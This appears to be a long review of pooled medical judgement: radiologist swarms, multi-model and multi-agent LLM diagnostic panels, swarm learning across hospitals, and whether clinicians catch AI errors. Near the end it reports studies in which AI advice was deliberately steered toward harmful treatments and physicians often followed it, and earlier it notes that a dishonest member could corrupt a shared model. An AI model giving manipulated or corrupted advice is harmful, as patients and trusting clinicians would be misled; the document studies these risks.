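Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019) ran the main medical test of a human swarm, reported in *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*. They used Swarm, a platform that the company Unanimous AI modelled on how honeybees choose a nest site. Each radiologist views the X-ray on one screen and a graphical puck on another. Five answers surround the puck, each a range for the probability of pneumonia: 0–5%, 5–25%, 25–65%, 65–85% and 85–100%. Everyone pulls the puck at once with a magnet icon until it settles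 on an answer. The radiologists are anonymous and can't talk to one another. Reaching an answer took 15 to 60 seconds per X-ray.

The software weights each person's pull by its estimate of how strongly they hold their view. According to IEEE Spectrum's *AI-Human “Hive Mind” Diagnoses Pneumonia*, it may treat someone who holds out for one answer as more convinced than someone who switches quickly. A stubborn radiologist could therefore gain influence without being right.

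Afterwards, the software turns the pulls into a single probability by averaging the midpoints of the ranges, weighting each by the square of the total force towards that range. In one published example, the group was split between 0–5% and 5–25%, with midpoints of 2.5% and 15%, and the result was 11.1%. This implies that the force towards the higher range was about one and a half times the force towards the lower one.

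Patel and colleagues recruited 13 radiologists from Stanford and Duke universities and divided them into groups of seven and six. Both groups read the same 50 chest X-rays, 20 of which showed pneumonia. For each X-ray, the radiologists first gave private estimates, and then each group gave a joint one. Two networks, CheXNet and CheXMax, also scored the X-rays. CheXNet was trained on the NIH collection, and CheXMax was the same network retrained on a newer collection with better labels. The table uses figures from the paper's tables because the paper's text mislabels some F1 scores as AUCs.

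| | Correct | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual radiologists, on average | 76% | 0.785 | 0.179 |
| Mean of the group's private estimates | 80% | 0.853 | 0.140 |
| Swarm | 84% | 0.868 | 0.134 |
| CheXNet | 70% | 0.685 | 0.210 |
| CheXMax | 82% | 0.938 | 0.287 |

The swarm clearly did better than a typical radiologist, but most of that gain came from pooling itself. A simple mean, which needs no special software, achieved about four-fifths of the rise in AUC. In each group, the swarm was right about 42 films and the mean about 40. Patel and colleagues report that this small difference in accuracy is statistically significant, but they found no significant difference in AUC.

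The radiologists often misread the same films, so pooling their judgements removed few errors. In the group of seven, individuals read 75% of the films correctly on average, and their majority vote was correct for 78%. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been correct for about 93%, with three or four films wrong instead of 11.

The Brier score is a mean squared error, so the formula above can also estimate how much the errors overlapped, if r includes any shared bias. In the group of seven, individuals had an average Brier score of 0.188, and the mean of their estimates scored 0.145. This implies an r of about 0.73. The same calculation gives about 0.78 for the group of six. With r at 0.73, the mean estimate of an unlimited number of similar radiologists would have scored about 0.138, and the swarm of seven scored 0.139. Part of this overlap is unavoidable, because every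 reader is likely to give too low a probability if early pneumonia has left no sign on a film.

### Good ranking with poor probabilities

CheXMax ranked the films better than either group of radiologists, but its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 a tool would get by giving every patient a 50% chance of pneumonia. Its probabilities centred on about 4%, so the researchers set its threshold at 4.008%, which had balanced sensitivity and specificity well on other films. CheXMax therefore classified a patient with a score of 5% as having pneumonia. If the patient did have it, the squared error for that score was about 0.90, even if every healthy patient scored lower.

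Such errors don't change the order of the scores, so they don't affect the AUC. Recalibration could probably have corrected much of the problem, so the swarm's better Brier score doesn't show that the radiologists got more information from the films.

The network, CheXMax, missed fewer cases than the swarms but gave more false positives. Its sensitivity was 90% and its specificity 77%, compared with 70% and 93% for the swarms. Patel and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. They kept the network's answer when its score was well above or below the threshold, and used the swarm's answer for the 20 films that scored between 2.5% and 5.5%. Accuracy rose from 82% to 91%.

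Both groups read the 20 deferred films, which gave 40 swarm readings. Eleven of them overturned the network's answer, always from pneumonia to no pneumonia, and ten of the eleven were right. The published counts imply that these ten came from only five films, which both groups cleared. The other reading missed a case of pneumonia that the network had correctly diagnosed.

Deferral didn't help with missed disease. CheXMax missed two of the 20 pneumonias and, judging by the counts, both films were deferred and both groups missed them too. Pooling the network with radiologists removed false alarms because the two raised different ones, but it couldn't remove errors they shared. The study doesn't show whether deferral needs a swarm, because the researchers didn't report results for sending the same films to one radiologist or for using a simple mean.

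### How much the Stanford result can support

With only 50 films, each swarm's 84% has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 94%. The researchers also tested other deferral ranges and found a similar improvement as long as the network deferred between 6% and 32% of films. This is reassuring, but they used the same 50 films for this test.

The reference standard is a more serious limitation. A film counted as pneumonia only if the radiologist who first reported it had diagnosed pneumonia, the patient had taken antibiotics, and later images and a follow-up visit showed improvement. It counted as negative only if the first radiologist had found no pneumonia, a CT scan within a day confirmed this, and the patient had not received antibiotics. These rules exclude any film that the first radiologist misread. The test leaves out many of the cases that radiologists are most likely to misread in the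 same way, so it may make pooling look more effective than it is.

Some of the swarm's improvement may also have come from a second look, because each group gave its joint answer just after its members had studied the film alone. A fair comparison would have let the individuals reconsider their own estimates too. CheXMax also had an advantage, because its training films came from Stanford, like the test films.

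Four of the 19 authors came from Unanimous AI, including its founder, Louis Rosenberg, which makes independent replication more important but doesn't invalidate the results. IEEE Spectrum reported that in an earlier pilot with eight radiologists, the swarm was 33% more accurate than individuals. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the platform from that of averaging.

Swarms also take a lot of doctors' time. Each group spent two hours on the 50 films, including the private readings, so the group of seven used about 17 minutes of radiologist time per film. Matthew Lungren, one of the Stanford researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that radiologists were unlikely to use the platform for the hundreds of X-rays they see each day. He thought it would suit difficult cases and meetings in which quieter doctors might otherwise not be heard.

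### Later human swarms

Shah, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists*, tested the same platform at the University of California, San Francisco. Three specialist radiologists looked for damage to the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, on 36 MRI scans. They read the scans alone and then, at least 15 days later, as a swarm. The reference standard was what a surgeon saw inside the joint, so it did not require a radiologist's agreement.

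| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 13% |
| Most confident radiologist | 95% | 33% |
| Swarm | 90% | 53% |

The swarm correctly identified eight of the 15 normal knees as normal, compared with two for the majority vote, but it missed two of the 21 damaged ones. It classified 27 of the 36 knees correctly, and the majority vote 23. Some of the difference may only mean that the swarm was more cautious about reporting damage, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to show a significant difference. The radiologists also saw only one of the several image sequences they would normally use.

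Readers with similar training can agree on a mistake. When five radiology residents assessed knees for damage, their majority vote called every normal knee damaged. Working as a swarm, they correctly identified a third of the normal knees, with a sensitivity of 95%.

Neither study compared the swarm with an ordinary conversation, which is how hospital teams usually pool their judgement. *Improving Surgical Decision-Making using Artificial Swarm Intelligence* (Houwink, 2024), a master's thesis, made that comparison at Leiden University Medical Center. Specialists judged from CT scans and case histories whether surgeons could remove a pancreatic tumour. The swarm and the discussion gave the same answer for every patient, and that answer matched what surgeons later found in 57.1% of cases. Four patients out of seven would give that percentage, so the test was probably very small. The result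 still suggests that a new way of reaching agreement may not help if everyone depends on the same scan.

### Language models that fail together

A developer can build a panel by asking several language models the same question or by prompting one model to take several roles. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make different mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 general-knowledge questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel may therefore reduce the variety of errors that pooling relies on.

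*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models forecasting events. At that correlation, averaging three models makes the typical error only 8% smaller than one model's. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.2, averaging three forecasters would reduce the error by about a third. However, the human figures come from other research and may reflect easier questions or a different mix of people. The Stanford radiologists' errors seem to have overlapped about as much as the models' did, although the two calculations aren't identical.

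A majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but voting could not identify which one. Models may share fewer errors on medical questions, but a hospital would still have difficulty picking out a lone correct answer.

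### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

The best-known medical panel is Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and must ask questions or order tests to get further findings, which another language model reveals only on request. One model takes all five roles on the panel: keeping a ranked list of likely diagnoses, choosing tests, arguing against the leading diagnosis, objecting to poor-value tests, and checking the panel's work for consistency.

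| | Correct | Cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel, o3 in every role | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Panel with a spending limit | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The single panel's gain over o3 was about ten cases and wasn't statistically significant. Weaker models gained more, and the average improvement across models was 11 percentage points. The combined panels were significantly more accurate than o3 alone, but this method required running the whole process several times and using a further panel to choose the answer. The main comparison was with a single run of o3, so it doesn't show whether several ordinary runs would have done as well.

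These impressive savings may not require a panel. The prompt for o3 alone included an instruction to request enough tests and didn't mention cost, whereas the panel had a role devoted to cost. A single model with the same instruction might also order fewer tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The model alone treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

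Microsoft also reported that 21 physicians correctly diagnosed 20% of the cases they attempted. They were generalists working on cases chosen for their difficulty, without colleagues, search engines or textbooks, so the result doesn't show how often such doctors would fail in practice. The benchmark had no healthy patients, so it could not measure how often the panel would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

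### One model with the same amount of computation

A panel that talks for several rounds uses far more computation than a single answer, so a fair test gives the simpler method the same computing budget, as with swarm optimisers. Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026), in *Social Chain of Thought*, ran such a test with Qwen-2.5-32B, an openly available model from 2024, on 570 short cases with several correct diagnoses each. The panel had five specialist roles that listed diagnoses separately, challenged one another and voted.

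The panel's final lists included 60.7% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 53.1% for a single answer and 53.7% for a majority vote over 35 answers from the same model. This is the best evidence here that discussion can help more than repeated answers do. The two methods were only roughly matched, because the panel's roles also had to process one another's arguments, which probably took more computation than 35 short answers.

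Assigning different roles did little to make the errors differ. Their correlation was 0.65 between different roles and 0.69 between repeated runs of the same role. With five readers, the formula gives a typical error 15% below one reader's for different roles and 13% below for the same role. The panel's procedure may explain more of the gain than the roles do, because the panel put every suggestion on a shared list for discussion, whereas a majority vote discards a diagnosis that appears in only a few answers.

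For some newer models, the panel found more of the correct diagnoses mainly by listing more diagnoses, including more wrong ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested on 100 cases, the share of correct diagnoses found rose from 51.5% to 55.8%, but the share of listed diagnoses that were correct fell from 46.0% to 40.8%. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, fell for four of the eight models. The voting rule may have contributed, since it gave more weight to roles that proposed more diagnoses and used words such as "evidence" and "mechanism", whether or not their diagnoses were right.

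Coburn and colleagues also conclude that panels help most with hard cases. The single model gave no correct diagnosis in 89 cases on average, and the panel gave at least one correct diagnosis in 48 of those. But the researchers defined hard cases as those on which the single model had scored badly. Any second attempt would improve on some of those results by chance, so part of the apparent benefit may not come from the panel.

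*Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Almasoud, 2026) found almost no benefit from pooling when it tested GPT-5.1 on 302 rare-disease cases. The single model scored 48.5%, counting half marks for near misses. A simulated hierarchy of junior and senior doctors scored 50.0%, and three simulated specialists with a chairman scored 49.8%. The hierarchy queried the model three times per case but gained only the equivalent of about five more correct diagnoses.

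A formal debate was much worse, at 27.3%. One role proposed a diagnosis, another had to find evidence against it, however strong the diagnosis was, and a judge decided. The correct diagnosis came up in 44.0% of the debates, but the judge often rejected it. Requiring an objection to every diagnosis, including the correct ones, is probably harmful. Criticism isn't necessarily harmful, since Microsoft's panel also had a role that argued against the leading diagnosis.

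Other results are more favourable to panels. The team that assembled those 302 cases had earlier reported that a panel beat both a single answer and repeated sampling. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) also reports gains on three datasets, with smaller gains for models that already did well alone. However, its repeated-sampling baseline combined only three answers, so it probably used less computation than the panel. Much of the evidence is consistent with panels helping weaker models more, but differences in study design make it hard to be sure.

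Nori and colleagues put computing costs at about $0.15 per case, which is little compared with the cost of medical tests. Delay may matter more in an emergency, since *ConfAgents* (2025) reports that a panel can take nearly 50 times as long as one model, often for a marginal gain. Another risk is that a panel's transcript can look like a real consultation, but *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) warns that simulating specialist roles doesn't by itself establish clinical validity.

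### Mixing doctors and language models

Doctors and language models together make more varied errors than readers of the same kind, so combining them should help more than adding another reader of the same kind. Zöller, Berger and colleagues tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), using 2,133 written cases, 40,762 answers from physicians and answers from five language models. Each answer was a ranked list of diagnoses. A diagnosis got 1 point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, and the researchers weighted these points by how accurate the source of the list had been on other cases.

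The five models together were better than any one of them at including the correct diagnosis in a list of five, but no better than the best model at ranking it first. Adding even one physician improved the result, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, an individual physician included it 30–38% of the time, depending on the model. Physicians included it in 51% of all cases, so the cases the models missed were also harder for physicians, but the models' and physicians' errors overlapped only partly.

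The models date from around 2024, and stronger ones may leave fewer mistakes for doctors to correct. The physicians answered separately from the models, and the researchers combined the answers afterwards. In a clinic, a doctor who sees the model's answer first may adopt its mistake, and the two would then share more errors than they did in this study.

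## Does training across many hospitals remove the errors?

Combining several readers helps little when they have all learned from similar films. Hospitals can add variety by training one model on data from all their patients, and swarm learning lets them do this without sharing patient records. The model learns from more patients and a wider range of scanners, ages and local habits, which can reduce errors caused by too few training patients or too little variety among them. However, most of the errors that a model would learn from the pooled records remain.

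### One round of swarm learning

Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021) introduced swarm learning in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning*. Suppose three hospitals want to train a pneumonia network together. They start with identical copies, and each trains its copy on its own X-rays for an agreed number of steps. They then send their parameters to one member, the leader for that round, which merges them and sends the result back. Every hospital continues training from the merged version, and after many rounds they all have the same network.

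The leader usually merges by taking a weighted average. If a parameter has the values P₁, P₂ and P₃ at the three hospitals, and the hospitals have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the merged value is

P = (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

Each hospital's value is often weighted by its number of training patients. If three hospitals have 500, 300 and 200 patients and values of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.1, the merged value is 0.53, compared with 0.4 under equal weighting. The leader repeats this calculation for every parameter in the network.

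Some algebra shows why this can work almost as well as pooling the records. In the simplest form of training, hospital k starts from P and takes one step to P − ηgₖ, where η is the step size and gₖ is how steeply the error rises with the parameter, averaged over that hospital's patients. If the leader weights the hospitals by their numbers of patients, the merged value is P − ηg, where g is the same average over all the patients together, and this is exactly the step a single computer holding all the records would take. In practice, hospitals take many steps between merges to communicate less, so their copies drift apart and the match is only approximate.

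### Working without a central server

Federated learning can use the same arithmetic, but a permanent central server does the merging. Whoever runs the server has more control than the other members, and training stops if the server fails. In swarm learning, a different hospital can lead each round, and the members coordinate through a blockchain, a shared record that each of them stores and none can alter alone. It records the network's members, the progress of training and which hospital leads the next merge. Only approved hospitals can join.

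Removing the server changes who controls the training, but it shouldn't change the accuracy. A server and a rotating leader that use the same weights and merge equally often would produce the same network. If swarm learning beats training at a single hospital, federated learning should too.

The blockchain can confirm that a hospital sent its parameters but not that its labels were correct. A faulty or dishonest member could also damage the shared model by sending corrupted parameters. Keeping the records at the hospital does not guarantee privacy either, because parameters can sometimes reveal information about the patients whose records were used in training. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues claim that the method fully meets local confidentiality rules by design, but their article reports no attempt to extract patient data from the parameters.

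### The 2021 study

Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues trained networks to recognise leukaemia, tuberculosis and COVID-19 from more than 16,400 blood transcriptomes, which record the activity of thousands of genes in a blood sample. They also trained networks to recognise several lung findings from more than 95,000 chest X-rays. In most experiments, the "hospitals" were parts of existing datasets that the researchers divided among separate programs on two servers.

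The swarm networks were almost always more accurate than networks trained on one part of the data. Their accuracy was close to that of networks trained on the pooled data, and sometimes equal to it. When the researchers divided three tuberculosis sites into six smaller ones, the single-site networks got worse, but the swarm network did not.

Outperforming a model trained at a single site is a fairly easy test, since each site had only a fraction of the patients. The comparison with pooled data is more informative, because it suggests that keeping the records apart reduces accuracy only slightly. For the X-rays, however, neither comparison tests the effect of differences between hospitals, because all the films, including those used for testing, came from the NIH collection.

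The COVID-19 experiments are better evidence that variety helps, because the blood samples came from several European medical centres. Six centres supplied 80% of their samples for training and the rest for testing. Networks trained at one centre failed on samples from the others, but the swarm network succeeded. The result was similar in a smaller experiment with three training centres and a fourth that supplied only test samples. Some of the researchers worked for Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which developed the software, so tests by other groups are particularly useful.

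### Breast scans from three countries

One such test is *Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection* (Saldanha, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a network to detect cancer on MRI scans, using computers in Dresden, Zurich and Cambridge. The Dresden computer held a public collection of scans from Duke University's hospital in the US, so Duke didn't take part. The three sites had scans from 1,225 patients in total. The team tested the network on 422 patients in Aachen and 144 in Athens, none of whom came from a hospital that supplied training scans.

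| | Duke data alone | Zurich alone | Cambridge alone | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aachen: AUC | 0.743 | 0.538 | 0.703 | 0.807 |
| Aachen: sensitivity | 64% | 43% | 59% | 77% |
| Aachen: specificity | 82% | 82% | 83% | 81% |
| Athens: AUC | 0.729 | 0.520 | 0.673 | 0.821 |
| Athens: sensitivity | 65% | 40% | 58% | 74% |
| Athens: specificity | 77% | 80% | 77% | 80% |

The swarm network found more cancers at about the same specificity, so it separated cancer from healthy tissue better and wasn't simply flagging more scans. This is good evidence that collaboration can help at hospitals outside the network. But the swarm network missed about a quarter of the cancers, and Saldanha and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models trained on much larger datasets did better.

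The gain may come from the number of patients as much as from their variety. The swarm network was trained on nearly twice as many patients as the Duke network and more than four times as many as the Zurich one. The study doesn't include a network trained on the pooled records of all three sites, which would show how much accuracy the swarm method loses.

Saldanha and colleagues compared swarm and pooled training in a simulation that divided the Duke data among three computers. On held-out Duke patients, the AUC was 0.792 for the swarm and 0.824 for pooled training. In Aachen, it was 0.774 for the swarm and 0.742 for pooled training. They suggest that swarm networks may transfer better to new hospitals, but neither difference was statistically significant.

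It is also unclear how well the network would work in screening. Every woman in the Duke data had breast cancer, and most of the healthy examples were the same women's other breasts. In a screening programme, nearly all the women would be healthy, and many of the cancers would be smaller.

### A fracture network with fewer hospitals than it seems

*Swarm learning network for privacy-preserving and collaborative deep learning assisted diagnosis* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of three Chinese hospitals for detecting fractures of the tibial plateau, the top of the shin bone. According to its tables, however, all 3,027 training patients came from one hospital in Wuhan, and the researchers divided them among three nodes in a ratio of 5:3:2. The study therefore measures the loss from keeping data apart more than the gain from using data from different hospitals.

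Two networks with similar AUCs can differ considerably at the threshold that a hospital uses. On 800 X-rays from another hospital, half of them with fractures, the AUC was 0.953 for the swarm network and 0.961 for a network trained on the pooled data. Specificity was about 92% for both, but sensitivity was 74.0% for the swarm network and 84.3% for the pooled one. The swarm network would have missed 104 of the 400 fractures and the pooled network 63.

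Xie and colleagues report 90% accuracy for the swarm network on these X-rays, but their sensitivity and specificity would give about 83%. The sensitivity gap should still be taken seriously because there was a smaller one on the internal test (93.5% for the swarm and 98.7% for pooled training).

In one of the study's experiments, the fracture types were divided among the nodes so that no type appeared at more than one. The swarm network's accuracy on the internal test was 94.4%, compared with 96.0% when the types were evenly spread. Hospitals that see different kinds of injury may therefore be able to make up for gaps in each other's training data.

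### Rare categories can get worse

In *SwarmMAP*, Saldanha, Goepp and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify cell types from gene activity. Rare cells pose the same difficulty as rare diseases, although identifying cell types isn't a diagnostic task. Swarm training did about as well as pooled training on average across the heart, lung and breast data. For respiratory basal cells in the lung, however, accuracy fell from 82% with pooled training to less than 10% with swarm training. One of the four lung datasets contained only 11 of these cells.

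The breast data followed a similar pattern. Swarm training did worse than pooled training on 10 of the 11 cell subtypes that pooled training identified correctly less than half the time. It did as well or better on 10 of the 11 subtypes that pooled training identified correctly more than half the time.

A likely reason is that training at a site with few examples of a category does little to keep that category separate in the network, yet the site's parameters still count in the average. Hospitals that train a network together could have the same problem with a rare tumour.

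### What a new hospital adds

*Swarm Learning And Clinical Data* (Mantovani, Scaglia and colleagues, October 2026) used simulations to test whether a hospital would gain from joining a network. The data came from two databases of intensive care patients at one Boston hospital, and the task was to recognise admissions with a diagnosis of sepsis. A newcomer joined two, three or four existing members and brought between 2.5% and 90% of the total data. The researchers gave every member similar patients so that only the amount of data would differ.

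A hospital joining the network clearly benefited when it had about 30% of the data or less. With a larger share, it did about as well alone, and in some cases slightly better. The existing members benefited most when the new hospital brought more than half of the data, so the hospitals that would help a network most may have little reason to join.

In the smaller database, a new member raised the network's AUC by up to 55%, but from a starting point barely better than chance, because the existing members had so little data. Pooled training reached an AUC of 0.857 on that database, and swarm training never matched it, so the network's AUC before that gain can't have been much above 0.55.

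Mantovani and colleagues found no clear case in which a newcomer made the network worse. That is reassuring about adding small members, but a real newcomer may have different patients, equipment and labels. They also report that members benefited almost equally, but they tested every member's model on the same patients, so they couldn't have detected a network that works well in a city hospital and badly in a rural one.

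If the hospitals really differ, the weighted average could itself make the benefits unequal. A hospital that supplies 80% of the patients has 80% of the weight, so a small hospital with unusual patients has little influence on the result. Equal weights would give the small hospital more influence, but its parameters are less reliable because they depend on fewer patients.

### Errors that merging keeps

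Averaging can weaken a pattern found at only one hospital, but it preserves a pattern that all of them share. For example, the misleading rule about asthma and pneumonia would remain if every hospital sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. In a logistic regression, the weights for asthma at three hospitals of equal size might be −0.5, −0.7 and −0.6. The merged weight would be −0.6, so the merged model would still predict a lower risk for patients with asthma.

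Swarm training can also teach a network to use differences between hospitals as a shortcut, as pooled training apparently did in the study by Zech and colleagues. A network trained on only one hospital's films can't learn this shortcut, because the films all come from the same place. But frequently merging the hospitals' networks is much like training on the pooled films, so a swarm would probably learn it too.

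Inconsistent labels cause a different problem. If one hospital counts every possible pneumonia as a case and another counts only confirmed ones, the merged network learns a compromise that matches neither definition. In the breast study, biopsies confirmed the Duke cancers, while Zurich selected scans that a radiologist had rated for the likelihood of cancer. Labels can vary even between experts at one site, as when specialists disagree about which genes identify a cell type. Keeping the records private makes such differences harder to find, because no one can directly compare images from two hospitals.

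The hospitals must also use the same inputs, since averaging a parameter makes sense only if it has the same role everywhere. *Mind the Missing Split* (2026) studies sites whose measurements only partly overlap, using random forests, which combine many decision trees. If an important measurement is missing, filling in a typical value is a poor substitute.

The merged network may need adjustment at every hospital that uses it. Suppose the three hospitals have 500, 300 and 200 training patients and pneumonia rates of 30%, 10% and 5%, which gives an overall rate of 19%. A network that is calibrated to the overall rate and cannot tell the hospitals apart will overstate the risk at the third hospital. The usual correction for disease frequency would lower a score of 62% there to about 27%. A network that can tell the hospitals apart may give the right probability without correction, but it does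 so by using the hospital as a sign of disease, and nobody can predict what it will do with films from a fourth hospital.

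## Do clinicians catch the model's mistakes?

Hospitals expect doctors to notice when a model is wrong, whether one hospital trained it or several did. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), regulators and hospitals both rely on clinicians as the final safeguard against a model's mistakes. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, calls this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), because doctors have to know when to overrule the software and when to defer to it.

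Clinicians need to catch a tool's mistakes and also accept its correct advice. Suppose a tool gives correct advice for 90 of every 100 patients. If the doctor catches half of the ten mistakes but wrongly overrules 5% of the correct advice, nine or ten patients still get the wrong decision, about as many as if the doctor had always followed the tool.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

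Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. A radiologist might think a film looks clear, read "suggestive of pneumonia" on the screen, and decide that a faint shadow near the heart must be the pneumonia. The bias can also lead the radiologist to look less carefully at films that the software hasn't flagged.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts, or stop reading them, after too many false ones. At Tufts, the revised Epic sepsis model gave 24 false alerts for every true one. A doctor who dismissed every alert would be right 96% of the time but miss every case of sepsis that only the model had detected.

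Automation bias and alert fatigue are both natural responses to a tool's track record. Doctors get little practice at spotting errors if their software is right 98% of the time. If it is nearly always wrong, they have little reason to read the next alert. Improving a tool's accuracy may therefore reduce alert fatigue but make automation bias worse.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would stop trusting an AI system once their own patients' results contradicted it. The study included two online experiments, one with 105 doctors and one with 118. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. The AI system classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each one, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had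 recovered.

The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
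|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 68 | 47 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label and believed it worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians how reliable the AI seemed and what they thought of AI in general. Neither answer predicted how often they gave the drug.

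In the first experiment, the physicians' choices helped to make the labels look right. At the treatment rates in the table, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 48% of the others would have recovered, because more of the first group got the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, and the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. A shortage of untreated patients can't explain the second experiment, where the average physician left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated, most of whom would have recovered, and still gave the drug a rating of 47.

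Real doctors know far more about their patients and usually have more than two options, so Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying these results to practice. The experiments also can't show whether doctors would be more sceptical of a colleague's labels, because all the labels came from an AI system.

Bad advice can also lead doctors to choose a harmful treatment. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer reviewed, in which researchers gave 225 physicians AI advice on written cases of intensive care patients with brain or nerve conditions. When the researchers deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, 49.4% of the targeted decisions were harmful, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound.

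Only two of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation. However, physicians can reject a suggestion without suspecting tampering, and they avoided harm in about half of the targeted decisions. If the sound advice helped physicians, the gap between 49.4% and 2.0% includes that benefit and so overstates the harm compared with having no advice. A model's accidental errors may also be easier to spot than advice designed to mislead.

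Training clinicians to use AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. Those whose GPT-4o advice contained deliberate errors did significantly worse than those whose advice had none. About 30% of the participants didn't consult it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the difference between the groups.

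These comparisons can't separate mistakes that doctors copied from mistakes they would have made anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also tested the AI in consultations where it ran in the background and physicians couldn't see its suggestions. Physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they saw it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore occur because doctors and models find the same cases misleading, which also limits pooling.

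Clinical experience seems to help people catch a model's mistakes. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students were more likely to defer to the AI. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

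A tool can raise doctors' average accuracy even if they rarely catch its errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects among 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. The model answered about 86% of the eligible questions correctly, so a doctor who would get 70% right alone could do better by copying every answer without checking any of them.

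### Sepsis doctors who improved on poor advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence here that doctors can overrule a weak tool. Their system recommended treatment to support the circulation of patients with sepsis. Judged on the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but it did significantly worse in complex cases.

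The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians several complex written cases each. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. Without AI, the physicians chose the best treatment in 47.1% of decisions, and they disagreed widely, choosing nearly eight different treatments per case on average. Physicians who saw the AI's simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, much more often than the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the AI.

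Sivaraman and colleagues also tested advice that left more of the reasoning to the physician, which they thought might limit reliance on bad recommendations. With one of these less prescriptive forms, physicians chose the best treatment in only 42.9% of decisions, significantly fewer than with simple recommendations. A simple recommendation may be easier to reject because it is specific.

The experiment measured choices on paper, with expert opinion as the reference standard, so it doesn't show whether more patients would survive. On a ward, doctors would also have less time per decision and other patients to think about.

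### Losing the skill to check

A doctor who seldom reads scans without help may get worse at it, and so become less able to judge the software. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* raises this concern and cites *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI that highlights possible growths on the video during some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

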